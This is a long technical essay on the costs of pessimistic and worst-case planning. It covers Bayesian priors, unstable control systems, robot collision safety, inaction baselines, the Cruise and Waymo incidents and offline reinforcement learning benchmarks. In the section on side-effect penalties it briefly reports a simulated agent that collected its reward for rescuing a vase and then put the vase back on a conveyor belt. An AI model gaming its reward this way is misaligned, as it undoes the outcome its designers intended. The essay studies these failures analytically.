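A bad prior can paralyse a Bayesian planner as thoroughly as the maximin rule would. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this for AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable world. They pick an arbitrary policy and construct a *dogmatic prior*, which gives high probability to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward for ever after any departure. Suppose the agent gives this world a probability of 91 per cent and expects a reward of more than 0.1, on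 a scale from 0 to 1, from following the policy. Departing is worth at most 0.09, so the agent keeps following the policy.

The threatening world works like the doomed twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof, so obedience never produces evidence against it. But a worst-case planner guards against the twin as soon as it enters the uncertainty set, while a Bayesian planner does so only if the twin is probable enough. Leike and Hutter's result therefore shows that averaging can lead to paralysis, but not that it would under a reasonable prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that any Bayesian mixture is vulnerable to paralyzing priors if its worlds allow mistakes that the agent cannot recover from.

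Extra exploration can reduce the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model at random according to its probability, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then draws again. This would lead an agent to try options it wrongly feared, but also options that were truly dangerous. In the version of the example where a bad option ends everything, an agent that drew a new model each round would almost certainly draw the good world within a few rounds and try the option, whichever world it was in.

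## Is doing nothing safe?

Doing nothing is safe if a system stays within safe limits when nobody controls it. A cleaning robot that stops in the middle of a room is in the way but harms nobody, while a car that stops steering on a motorway will probably crash within seconds. Caution is easiest to defend for systems like the cleaning robot. Bengio and colleagues, for example, assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice for a system that answers questions. If a planner driving the car rejected every action, it would probably cause a crash.

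### Systems that need constant control

With the rudder left alone, the boat's heading error grew sixfold in ten steps because the error's growth factor, a, was 1.2. If a were 0.9, the error would shrink to about a third of its original size in the same time, whatever the planner believed about the rudder. Engineers call a system stable if its errors die away on their own and unstable if they grow.

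Stein (2003), an engineer who worked on aircraft controls at Honeywell, warned in *Respect the Unstable* that his profession was operating more and more dangerous unstable systems without enough respect for the physical consequences. His everyday example is balancing a broomstick upright. Any lean makes the stick fall further, and a short stick falls faster than a long one. If all the weight is at the top, the lean grows at a rate of p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the stick, so it doubles every 0.69/p seconds. Stein compares two much larger systems with sticks:

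| System | Growth rate p (per second) | Time for an error to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10-foot stick | 1.8 | 0.39 s |
| Chernobyl reactor in its last seconds | 1.5 to 2.0 | 0.35 to 0.46 s |
| 1-foot stick | 5.7 | 0.12 s |
| X-29 aircraft at its least stable | 6 | 0.12 s |

The X-29 was an experimental jet with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to improve performance, which left it highly unstable at lower speeds. If its controller stopped sending commands, a small pitching error could grow about 400-fold in a second. Stein doubts that a pilot could fly it for long without automatic help.

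Even switching a system off may require action. At low power, the Chernobyl reactor produced more heat as more steam filled its tubes, and the extra heat produced more steam. To shut it down, a person or an automatic system had to push control rods into the core. On the night of the 1986 accident, the operators ran the reactor well below its legal minimum power and switched off circuits that would have shut it down automatically. Stein, who admits his account is very simplified, argues that there would otherwise have been enough time for an automatic shutdown. Instead, the rods went in too slowly, and the power rose to an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity.

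### When no controller comes with a guarantee

Suppose the boat's autopilot answers a heading error of x with a rudder command of −kx. The next error is then (a − bk)x, where b is the uncertain strength of the rudder. The error shrinks only if a − bk lies between −1 and 1, so b has to satisfy:

$$\frac{a-1}{k} < b < \frac{a+1}{k}$$

If the rudder is too weak, the correction can't keep up with the growth of the error. If it is too strong, the boat overshoots and ends up further off course on the other side. Changing k raises or lowers both limits together, so the strongest rudder in the uncertainty set must be less than (a + 1)/(a − 1) times as strong as the weakest. If b lies between b₀ − r and b₀ + r, this means that r must be less than b₀/a:

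| a | Change in the error if left alone | Uncertainty that still allows a guarantee (b₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | shrinks by 10% a step | any r |
| 1.05 | grows by 5% a step | r below 0.95 |
| 1.2 | grows by 20% a step | r below 0.83 |
| 2 | doubles every step | r below 0.50 |
| 4 | quadruples every step | r below 0.25 |

The faster the error grows, the less uncertainty the planner can tolerate, so the guarantee fails first for the systems that most need control. If b never changed, the planner could work it out from the effect of its first command. But if b may change at every step, a cleverer steering rule won't help, because for every command the set contains a value of b that stops the error from shrinking.

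The outcome depends on how the designer uses the uncertainty set. At a = 1.2 and r = 0.9, a guardrail that blocks any command lacking a guarantee would block every command, and the error would grow by 20 per cent a step. The maximin rule, as shown earlier, would still steer unless the rudder might work backwards. A Bayesian planner would also steer if it modelled b as drawn afresh at each step, with every value in the range equally likely. If that assumption is right, the error will grow on about 6 per cent of steps, but its typical (root-mean-square) size will fall by about 45 per cent a step.

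The X-29's designers faced a version of this problem. They could predict how the aircraft would respond to slow commands, but at higher frequencies its fuselage bent in ways that depended on its fuel, load and manoeuvres. Stein uses *available bandwidth* to mean the range of frequencies over which a system responds roughly as designed. The X-29's was about 40 radians a second, and a wider uncertainty set would have reduced it.

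Available bandwidth matters because feedback can only reduce disturbances at some frequencies by amplifying them at others. If S is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at frequency ω, then for a system with one unstable growth rate p, every controller that stabilises it satisfies a law discovered by Hendrik Bode:

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi p$$

For a stable system the total is zero. Stein compares the designer to somebody digging a ditch, who has to pile up the soil somewhere else. An unstable system starts with an extra heap of soil, and nearly all of it has to fit within the available bandwidth. For an idealised X-29 controller that performs well up to 3 radians a second, the lowest possible peak of S is e^((πp + 3)/Ω), where Ω is the available bandwidth. The reciprocal, 1/S, gives the smallest error in the response of the feedback loop that could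 make the system unstable:

| Available bandwidth (radians a second) | Lowest possible peak of S | Smallest error that could destabilise the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.4 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0.11 |

As the designer allows for more uncertainty, the aircraft can tolerate less of it. If the designer keeps widening the set of possible errors, it will eventually include one large enough to destabilise the aircraft whatever controller they choose.

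Several teams looked for an X-29 controller that met the usual military safety margins, but none found one. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption, and it completed 374 test flights without incident. That record doesn't show that the margins were pointless, since Saab's JAS-39 Gripen, which was about half as unstable, crashed in 1989 and again in 1993, after engineers had redesigned its control laws. A strict test is easier to defend before take-off, when engineers can still leave the aircraft on the ground, than in the air, when they can only choose the best controller available.

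Waiting too long can also make recovery impossible. *Control Limitations for Unstable Plants* (Skogestad, Havre and Larsson, 2002) notes that stabilising an unstable plant requires active use of its controls, and may be impossible if noise or disturbances require larger control inputs than are available. Suppose the boat's rudder (with a = 1.2 and b = 1) can remove at most one degree of error at each step. The autopilot can correct any error below five degrees, because such an error grows by less than one degree a step. If the boat starts one degree off course and the planner waits for better information, the error reaches 4.3 degrees after eight steps, which the autopilot can still correct, and 5.2 degrees after nine, which it cannot.

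### Inevitable collisions

Roboticists call such a point of no return an inevitable collision state, which Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines as a state from which the robot will eventually hit something whatever it does. In a standard example from *The region of inevitable collision*, a vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h two metres from a wall, and neither braking nor steering can prevent a crash. A safe planner therefore has to avoid these states as well as collisions.

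Stopping isn't always enough to do so. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, considers a robot on a single track. If it travels at speed v and can brake or accelerate at a rate of up to A, it needs a distance of v²/2A to stop. If an object is coming towards it at a constant speed w, the robot has to stop and then reverse until it is moving as fast as the object, so it needs a gap of:

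$$d = \frac{(v + w)^2}{2A}$$

At 20 metres a second, with A = 5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 40 metres to avoid a fixed obstacle but 90 metres to avoid one approaching at 10 metres a second. If it just stops, the approaching object will run into it. Fraichard examined the methods used by several museum tour-guide robots and an automated wheelchair, and found that none could guarantee safety among moving objects. He suggested, while admitting he meant to provoke, that these machines had avoided collisions only because the people around them took care to keep out of their way.

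Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, consider a robot that can see only part of its surroundings and doesn't know where anything will go next. They assume the worst by surrounding every possible moving object with a disc that grows at the object's top speed. They also place discs along the edge of the robot's view, because moving objects may be hiding just beyond it. Eventually the discs cover the whole floor, and no path is certain to stay free of collisions forever.

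Bouraine and colleagues decide that it is "better [to] guarantee less than guarantee nothing", so they guarantee only *passive motion safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. The planner then only has to look ahead for as long as the robot takes to stop. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres a second and takes one second and one metre to stop, and people can also move at up to 2 metres a second. A person could cover two metres while the robot stops, so the robot can keep going as long as every person and every hidden area in its path is more than three metres away. Bouraine and colleagues prove that their navigation method always leaves the robot able to stop in time. If every other moving object followed the same rule, there would be no collisions.

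The guarantee doesn't prevent collisions with things that can't stop. A car stalled on a level crossing satisfies it even with a train approaching. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* therefore also studies a stronger property, "passive friendly" safety, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. Stronger guarantees are hard to get without more conservatism. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most methods of approximating inevitable collision states are either overly conservative or fail to guarantee safety, and its own method achieves permanent safety in only two special cases.

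### Inaction as a baseline

Some designers build inaction into the reward itself. They want an AI agent to do its task without needless damage, such as breaking a vase that stands in its way, but they can't list everything it shouldn't break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore deduct a penalty for side effects. At each step, the agent receives:

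$$\text{task reward} - \beta \times d(\text{actual state},\ \text{baseline state})$$

Here d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β, which is unrelated to Cohen and Hutter's β, weights the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, such as a diner eating a plate of sushi. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In one simulation, an agent collected its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

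The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems in the simulations. It compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had acted as it did up to the last step and then done nothing. The rescued vase is already off the belt by then, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Problems arise when doing nothing for one step leads to disaster. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving on a winding road, and the car would crash wherever the agent stopped steering. The crash would also spill the coffee in the car, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

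Suppose an undamaged car is worth 1 for whatever its owner may want to do next, a car with coffee on the seats is worth 0.9, and a wreck is worth 0. Some penalties count only losses compared with the baseline, while others count every difference:

| Outcome | Loss compared with doing nothing | Difference from doing nothing | Loss compared with following the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car undamaged | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
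| Coffee spilled | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Car wrecked | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Penalizing only losses relative to inaction is useless here, because inaction would also wreck the car, so the agent gets no penalty for wrecking it. Penalizing every difference from inaction is worse, because the agent then gets the largest penalty for keeping the car undamaged. Following the road is a sensible baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest it, but they say such a baseline is hard to define in a way that would work for other tasks.

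Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same objection about a car on a highway. They add that going back to the start may not help, because the car is already moving at the start if the agent takes over from a human driver. Experts could write a baseline policy they know to be safe, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues call designing safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

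An inaction baseline can also paralyse an agent. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually produces a world very different from the one in which the agent did nothing. Lindner and colleagues explain that the agent will then do nothing unless the designer makes the penalty very small, and that a penalty that small may no longer prevent real damage.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

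On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road safety regulator, describes software designed to minimise danger and disruption after a collision. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on where the impact came, how severe it seemed and who else was involved.

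The car braked hard and steered right but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. The software misclassified the impact as a side collision and made the car pull over. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2023), the car failed to detect that she was pinned underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries. The paper adds that Cruise at first misrepresented what had happened, which is a reason to treat the company's account with some care. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the new version would have kept the car stationary.

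Here the null action would have been safer. The car had already stopped, and the harm came from an active fallback that relied on a single interpretation of the collision. A worst-case planner that also considered that a person might be under the car would probably have stayed still. But it would have had to consider that possibility after every collision, including those where staying in a traffic lane risks a second crash.

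### The Waymo cars that stopped

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and sometimes ask a person to confirm that choice. Waymo set up these checks early on, "out of an abundance of caution", and found that they worked well during smaller power cuts.

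This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Waymo admits that slow responses added to the congestion in some cases. Fortune (2025) reports that cars stopped or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and quotes a local newspaper as saying that they blocked intersections. Waymo suspended its service and had the cars park until it could return them to its depots, partly to keep them out of the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo doesn't say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited. It has since given its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively.

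Companies generally program driverless cars to stop in uncertain situations, according to Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, in a second Fortune article (2025). A stationary car satisfies passive motion safety because it cannot be moving when a collision happens, but this guarantee does not cover the harm from blocking an ambulance. One stopped car is usually a nuisance, but the danger rises when the same event stops much of a fleet.

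Neither company describes its software as a worst-case planner, so these cases are evidence about fallbacks and not about the maximin rule. They also support opposite conclusions about staying still, since Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still and Waymo's cars did the opposite.

### Backup controllers

One response to unsafe inaction is a tested backup controller, such as the one Dalrymple and colleagues want for self-driving cars. The right backup depends on the machine. Bouraine and colleagues mention braking for a car and circling for a plane, which would fall if it stopped. Stein describes how the X-29 aircraft carried three identical digital channels, with three simpler analogue ones in case all the digital ones failed in the same way.

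Backups work best against failures that happen independently. Stein writes that even the best electronic equipment fails about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 hours. If each of three channels has a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour and the system needs two of them, the chance of losing control in that hour is only about three in 100 million. But a design error can affect every channel at once. The first Gripen had three digital channels and three analogue backups, and reports suggested that all its hardware was working when it crashed. Its control laws had commanded faster movements than its control surfaces could make. The backups did not help, probably because nothing had failed in a way that would have triggered them.

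The backup also has to take over while it can still correct the error. Suppose the boat's backup can remove only half a degree of error at each step, while the main controller can remove one degree. The backup can recover from errors below 2.5 degrees, so the switch has to happen before the error reaches that size, even though the main controller could correct errors of up to five degrees. A weak backup makes the whole system more cautious because the switch has to happen earlier.

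Testing a backup against rare events takes a long time. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the company's software would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A million-mile test would have had only a 1 to 10 per cent chance of encountering such a collision. To have a 95 per cent chance, Cruise would have needed a test of roughly 30 million to 300 million miles.

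If the uncertainty set is so wide that no controller is guaranteed to stabilise the aircraft, the backup controller isn't guaranteed to either. The designer then has to judge the backup against a narrower set, or accept it without a guarantee because it is the best option available.

### Handing over to a person

A person may understand a situation that the planner's models don't cover, and can take responsibility for a risky choice. But they need enough time to respond. A car at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in a ten-second handover, so something else has to steer it until the person is ready. On the X-29, even a one-second handover would be too slow. Cohen and Hutter's mentor also needs enough time to respond.

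Staffing is another problem, because many machines may need help at once. A plan that assumes their requests are independent can fail when a single cause affects many of them. Suppose a fleet of cars has ten operators, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 20 a minute. If five requests arrive every minute, few cars have to wait. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour a car that requests help has to wait 15 minutes.

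The person also has to choose well. At Chernobyl, the operators overrode the automatic protection. Stein criticises the plant's designers for relying on written rules when they could have installed hardware to enforce them.

### Continuing the status quo

A designer could instead make a status-quo policy the fallback. For a car on a bend, this means following the road by continuing to steer towards the middle of the lane. The designer has to preserve that rule and not just the last command, because a car that repeats its last steering angle will leave the road as soon as the bend changes.

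This is a natural fallback for the methods that learn from recorded data, and Petrik and colleagues' comparison with a baseline policy would protect it from being replaced by something worse. But a policy can look safe only because the record lacks the situation in which it fails. Cruise's cars commonly pulled over after a collision, which is sensible unless somebody is under the car. Waymo's cars had crossed dark signals and waited for confirmation during earlier, smaller power cuts, but the same routine caused trouble when a third of the city lost power.

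For doing nothing to be safe, the system must also be able to continue as before. A car can follow the road only while it can see the road, so it needs another way to stop safely if its cameras fail. If the planner takes over during an emergency, continuing as before may be its most dangerous option.

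## How much performance does pessimism cost?

Offline reinforcement learning is a good place to measure how much pessimism reduces performance, because researchers can often adjust the pessimism level with a single number, without changing the rest of the program. They train the program on a fixed dataset, run the resulting policy in a simulator and measure how much reward it collects. When Ni and colleagues did this, a light pessimism penalty made almost no difference to average scores on walking and running tasks, a heavy one cut them by more than a quarter, and even the lightest one ruined performance in mazes. But the effect varied widely between tasks, and on a few of them pessimism roughly doubled the score.

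Most of the scores below come from D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings from simulated robots. On its scale, a policy that acts at random scores about 0 and an expert about 100, though scores can fall outside this range. The robots include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running half-cheetah. Each dataset's label describes where its recordings came from. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "medium-replay" data from everything a learner did on the way to that level. "Medium-expert" data combine medium data with recordings of a fully trained policy.

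### Why offline learners overrate untried actions

Many learning programs estimate the value of each action a in each state s, written Q(s, a). They add the reward r to the discounted value of the action that looks best in the next state, s′:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that the program overrates, and the error then passes into the estimate for the previous step. If each step adds an error of 0.1, the total approaches 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. An offline learner cannot correct the error by trying the action, so it is most likely to overrate actions that are missing from its data.

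*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods on recorded behaviour. SAC, a standard method designed to learn by trial and error, scored −4.3 on the half-cheetah's medium data, which is worse than acting at random. A method that copied the recorded behaviour scored 36.1.

### Two remedies from 2020

MOPO, the program that Yu and colleagues built, learns a world model from the record and trains a policy inside it. To keep the policy from exploiting the model's errors, it deducts an uncertainty penalty from each predicted reward:

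$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here u measures how wrong the model might be about an action, and λ is the pessimism level. If u never understates the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised return is at most its true return, so the program maximises a guaranteed minimum. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = γ/(1 − γ) is large enough, which is 99 at γ = 0.99. An action whose predicted probabilities might be off by 1 per cent would then lose 0.99, nearly the maximum reward for a single step.

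Yu and colleagues also bound the performance lost to the penalty. For any policy π, MOPO's policy earns at least π's true return minus twice the total penalty that π would incur in the model. If the best policy earns 90 and incurs a total penalty of 5, MOPO's policy earns at least 80. If the best policy's penalty is 40 instead, that minimum falls to 10, but a recorded policy that earns 50 and incurs a penalty of 2 would raise it to 46.

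In practice nobody knows the model's true error. MOPO trains several models and sets u to the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. Because this is only an estimate, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ.

MOPO scored higher than MBPO, a similar program without MOPO's penalty, on 11 of 12 datasets, and averaged 36.7 to MBPO's 23.5. The exception was the hopper's medium-expert data, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and copying the recordings scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often cannot match an expert even when the expert's behaviour is in the data.

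A program trained with a penalty can still outperform the behavior in its recorded data, though. Yu and colleagues took recordings of the half-cheetah running and changed the reward to include jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO averaged 2,971 and MOPO averaged 4,017. MOPO bases its penalty on the model's estimated error, so it subtracts little reward for unrecorded actions that the model seems to predict well.

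The second remedy needs no world model. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CQL, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the learner favours. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the recorded results counteract this reduction for recorded actions, so it mainly affects other actions. Under mild conditions, CQL's estimates are lower bounds on the true values.

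*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates the size of this reduction to the gap between the learned policy and the recorded one. In an idealised case with no estimation error, it is a measure called the Pearson χ² divergence. For a policy that always takes an action which appears in a fraction f of the recordings, this works out as 1/f − 1:

| How often the action appears in the record | Divergence |
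|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 99 |
| Never | infinite |

This number depends only on how rare the action is, whether it is rare because it is foolish or because few of the people recorded were skilled enough to take it. In the same paper, CQL performed worse as the share of random behaviour in a mixture of random and expert recordings rose. That fits the formula, since adding random behaviour makes the expert's actions rarer.

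Penalties of this kind are still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, presents them as a common way to handle errors outside the recorded data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots and argues that the penalty lets a policy go cautiously beyond recorded behaviour.

### How penalties amount to worst-case planning

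Ni and colleagues show that methods like MOPO and CQL fit the framework of a robust Markov decision process, even though neither MOPO nor CQL searches through a list of models for the worst one. Ni and colleagues also derive the uncertainty set for some of these methods.

The simplest case is a program that excludes unrecorded actions. It behaves as though its uncertainty set contained every model that agrees with the record and sends any unrecorded action to a dead end, where rewards may take any value. The worst of these models gives the lowest possible reward forever, so if rewards range from −1 to 1 and γ is 0.99, every unrecorded action is worth −100. This is much like the doomed twin in Cohen and Hutter's proof, with one twin for each unrecorded action.

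Penalties correspond to a softer version, in which Nature may choose any model but has to pay for departing from the best guess, M*. If α is the price and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, Nature's best choice at one step leaves the planner with roughly:

$$\min_{M}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{M}[V(s')] + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(M, M^*)\big\} \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{M^*}[V(s')] - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\mathrm{Var}_{M^*}[V(s')]$$

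The last term is an uncertainty penalty. Suppose the next state's value has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The planner counts it as 49.5 at α = 100 and as 45 at α = 10. A lower α makes Nature more dangerous and the penalty larger, so 1/α acts as the pessimism level. Real programs match the formula only loosely, because they replace this variance with a measure such as the disagreement among several learned models.

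### A planner without a penalty

Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, a "neutral Bayesian" planner, to test whether offline learning needs explicit pessimism. They began with the simulated choice mentioned earlier, between a known option and an untried one. The known option gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and it is the only one in the training data. After a group of models was trained on this data, their predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried option as for the known one.

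Suppose the disagreement is 0.03 for the recorded option and 0.3 for the untried one. At λ = 2, the penalised planner values the recorded option at 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. It would value the untried option at only 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, even if it predicted a reward of 1 every time. This is why the heavily penalised agent never took the untried option. The Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the penalised one when the untried option was worse and clearly more when it was better.

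Robots are harder, because without a penalty the program again overrates untried actions. NEUBAY's main defence is to simulate much further ahead. A program that simulates H steps estimates an action's value as:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j}_{\text{simulated rewards}} + \underbrace{\gamma^H Q(s_H,a_H)}_{\text{estimate of the rest}}$$

The overestimation comes mostly from the last term, which shrinks as H grows. Ni and colleagues tested several fixed lengths, and averaging their results over the 12 D4RL walking and running datasets gives:

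| Steps simulated | Share of the last estimate's error that remains (γ = 0.99) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 14.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 24.8 |
| 256 | 8% | 70.6 |
| As many as the models support | varies | 80.1 |

Earlier programs usually simulated between 1 and 20 steps, because small errors in a world model build up. NEUBAY typically simulates 64 to 512 steps. It limits the build-up by normalising the model's internal signals, which bounds how far the predicted state can move in one step. It also uses 100 models, runs each simulation with a single one, and stops the simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data.

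NEUBAY doesn't lower the reward of uncertain actions, but it still uses uncertainty to decide how far to rely on its models. Its performance depends heavily on where it stops relying on them. When Ni and colleagues made it stop once the models disagreed more than they do on 90% of the recorded steps, it scored 5 or less on 16 of 28 datasets.

Long simulations can also help pessimistic programs. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that simulating much further ahead typically improved performance when combined with larger penalties. Ni and colleagues point to a more recent program, ADM-v2, which simulates whole episodes and performs well with a penalty. Its tests suggest that long simulations help most when the penalty is large and can reduce performance when it is small.

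### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results for pessimistic programs on four groups of tasks. Two groups, one from the D4RL collection and one from the NeoRL collection, involve walking and running. In Adroit, a robotic arm handles objects such as a pen or a hammer. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way to a goal.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic program with a world model |
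|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit (6) | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze (6) | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

A pessimistic program led in every group. On Adroit, a pessimistic program that used no world model scored even higher, at 35.2. NEUBAY had the highest average on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. But it beat most of the programs in the walking and running comparison, which shows that a program can come close to the best pessimistic ones on those tasks without a penalty.

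These programs differ in much more than their pessimism, including how long they trained. For a more direct test, Ni and colleagues added a penalty to NEUBAY itself. They scaled it so that, at λ = 1, an action with the average uncertainty of the recorded data loses one unit of reward, and an action ten times as uncertain loses ten. The average scores were:

| Tasks | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
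| D4RL walking and running (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The last two rows leave out five tasks on which NEUBAY scored at or near zero without a penalty.

The table probably overstates how much the penalty hurts performance, because Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's other settings for λ = 0 and kept them when they added the penalty. A program tuned for λ = 1 might have lost less. But tuning alone probably doesn't explain the collapse in the mazes, where the robot earns a reward only at the goal while the penalty applies at every step. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 300 steps away. At γ = 0.99, that reward is worth only 0.05 at the start. If walking through the maze adds just 0.01 more penalty per step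 than staying near the start, the extra penalties total about 0.95 after discounting, so the planner stays near the start.

This would explain why LEQ, which is also pessimistic, does so well in mazes. It gives more weight to its lower value estimates instead of penalizing each uncertain step. In mazes, at least, the form of the pessimism seems to matter as much as the amount.

On some datasets, adding a penalty to NEUBAY helped a lot:

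| Dataset | No penalty | Best result with a penalty | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 54.2 | 105.8 | 0.2 |
| Hopper, random | 24.5 | 48.2 | 0.04 |
| Pen, human recordings | 20.8 | 35.9 | 1 |

Without a penalty, the hopper reached only about half the achievable score on medium data. But each of these datasets needed a different λ, and at λ = 5 the hopper scored 18.8 on random data, below its score with no penalty.

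The results support dropping the penalty more strongly than they support learning while acting. When Ni and colleagues removed NEUBAY's memory, so that it could respond only to the current state, its average score fell from 80.1 to 75.8 on D4RL's walking and running tasks and rose from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL's. In the mazes it fell from 43.2 to 1.3. A robot apparently needs to remember what it has tried when it doesn't know the layout of a maze, but not when it is walking.

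### Data quality and coverage

Two properties of the record explain much of the pattern. *Quality* is how well the recorded policy performed, and *coverage* is how wide a range of states and actions it visited. Ni and colleagues sorted the 33 datasets by both and counted how often NEUBAY ranked among the best programs:

| Record | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|
| Low quality | 5 of 11 datasets |
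| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 5 of 7 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 3 of 15 |

When the recorded behaviour is poor, a planner that stays close to it will also do poorly. With a penalty of λ = 5, NEUBAY's score fell from 37.0 to 1.2 on random half-cheetah data and from 34.1 to zero on random walker data. Performance falls much less when the recorded behaviour is good. The same penalty lowered the hopper score on medium-expert data from 114.8 to 110.1.

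Narrow coverage is a problem for a planner that trusts its models, because the models were trained on too few kinds of action to predict the others well. Yu and colleagues suggested the same reason for MOPO's weaker results on medium data. Penalties don't always fix this. NEUBAY still fell short of the best programs on the half-cheetah's medium data at every penalty weight λ that Ni and colleagues tried.

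They also give a theoretical reason why poor coverage hurts a worst-case planner more. For each model in the uncertainty set, they divide its average squared error in the situations a policy would reach by its error on the recorded data. A high ratio means that a model can fit the recorded data and still be badly wrong in the situations the policy would reach. The worst-case measure takes the highest ratio in the set, while the Bayesian measure averages both errors over the models before dividing.

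Suppose one model has a probability of 99 per cent, an error of 0.02 along the policy's path and an error of 0.01 on the record. Another has a probability of 1 per cent, an error of 0.5 along the path and no error on the record. The second model's ratio of path error to record error is infinite, so the worst-case measure is infinite too. The Bayesian measure is about 2.5. Ni and colleagues use these measures to prove that the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin in some problems. The proof constructs one such problem, so it doesn't show how common such problems are.

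### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism sometimes improves performance for a reason largely unrelated to model errors. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents using five offline learning algorithms and many datasets. For some agents, they replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. Many of these agents still learned to behave well. On several hopper datasets, they did better than the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards.

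Pessimism and the way people collect data together explain this result. A recording of the hopper usually ends when the robot falls, and for these tests Li and colleagues also removed the final steps, in which it fell. Falling therefore took the robot outside the recorded data, where a pessimistic program assigns the lowest value. If every recorded reward is zero and leaving the data is worth −100, the best plan is to stay within the data for as long as possible, which means staying upright. The longest recordings also tended to be the ones in which the robot moved furthest, so a policy that imitated them earned a high score.

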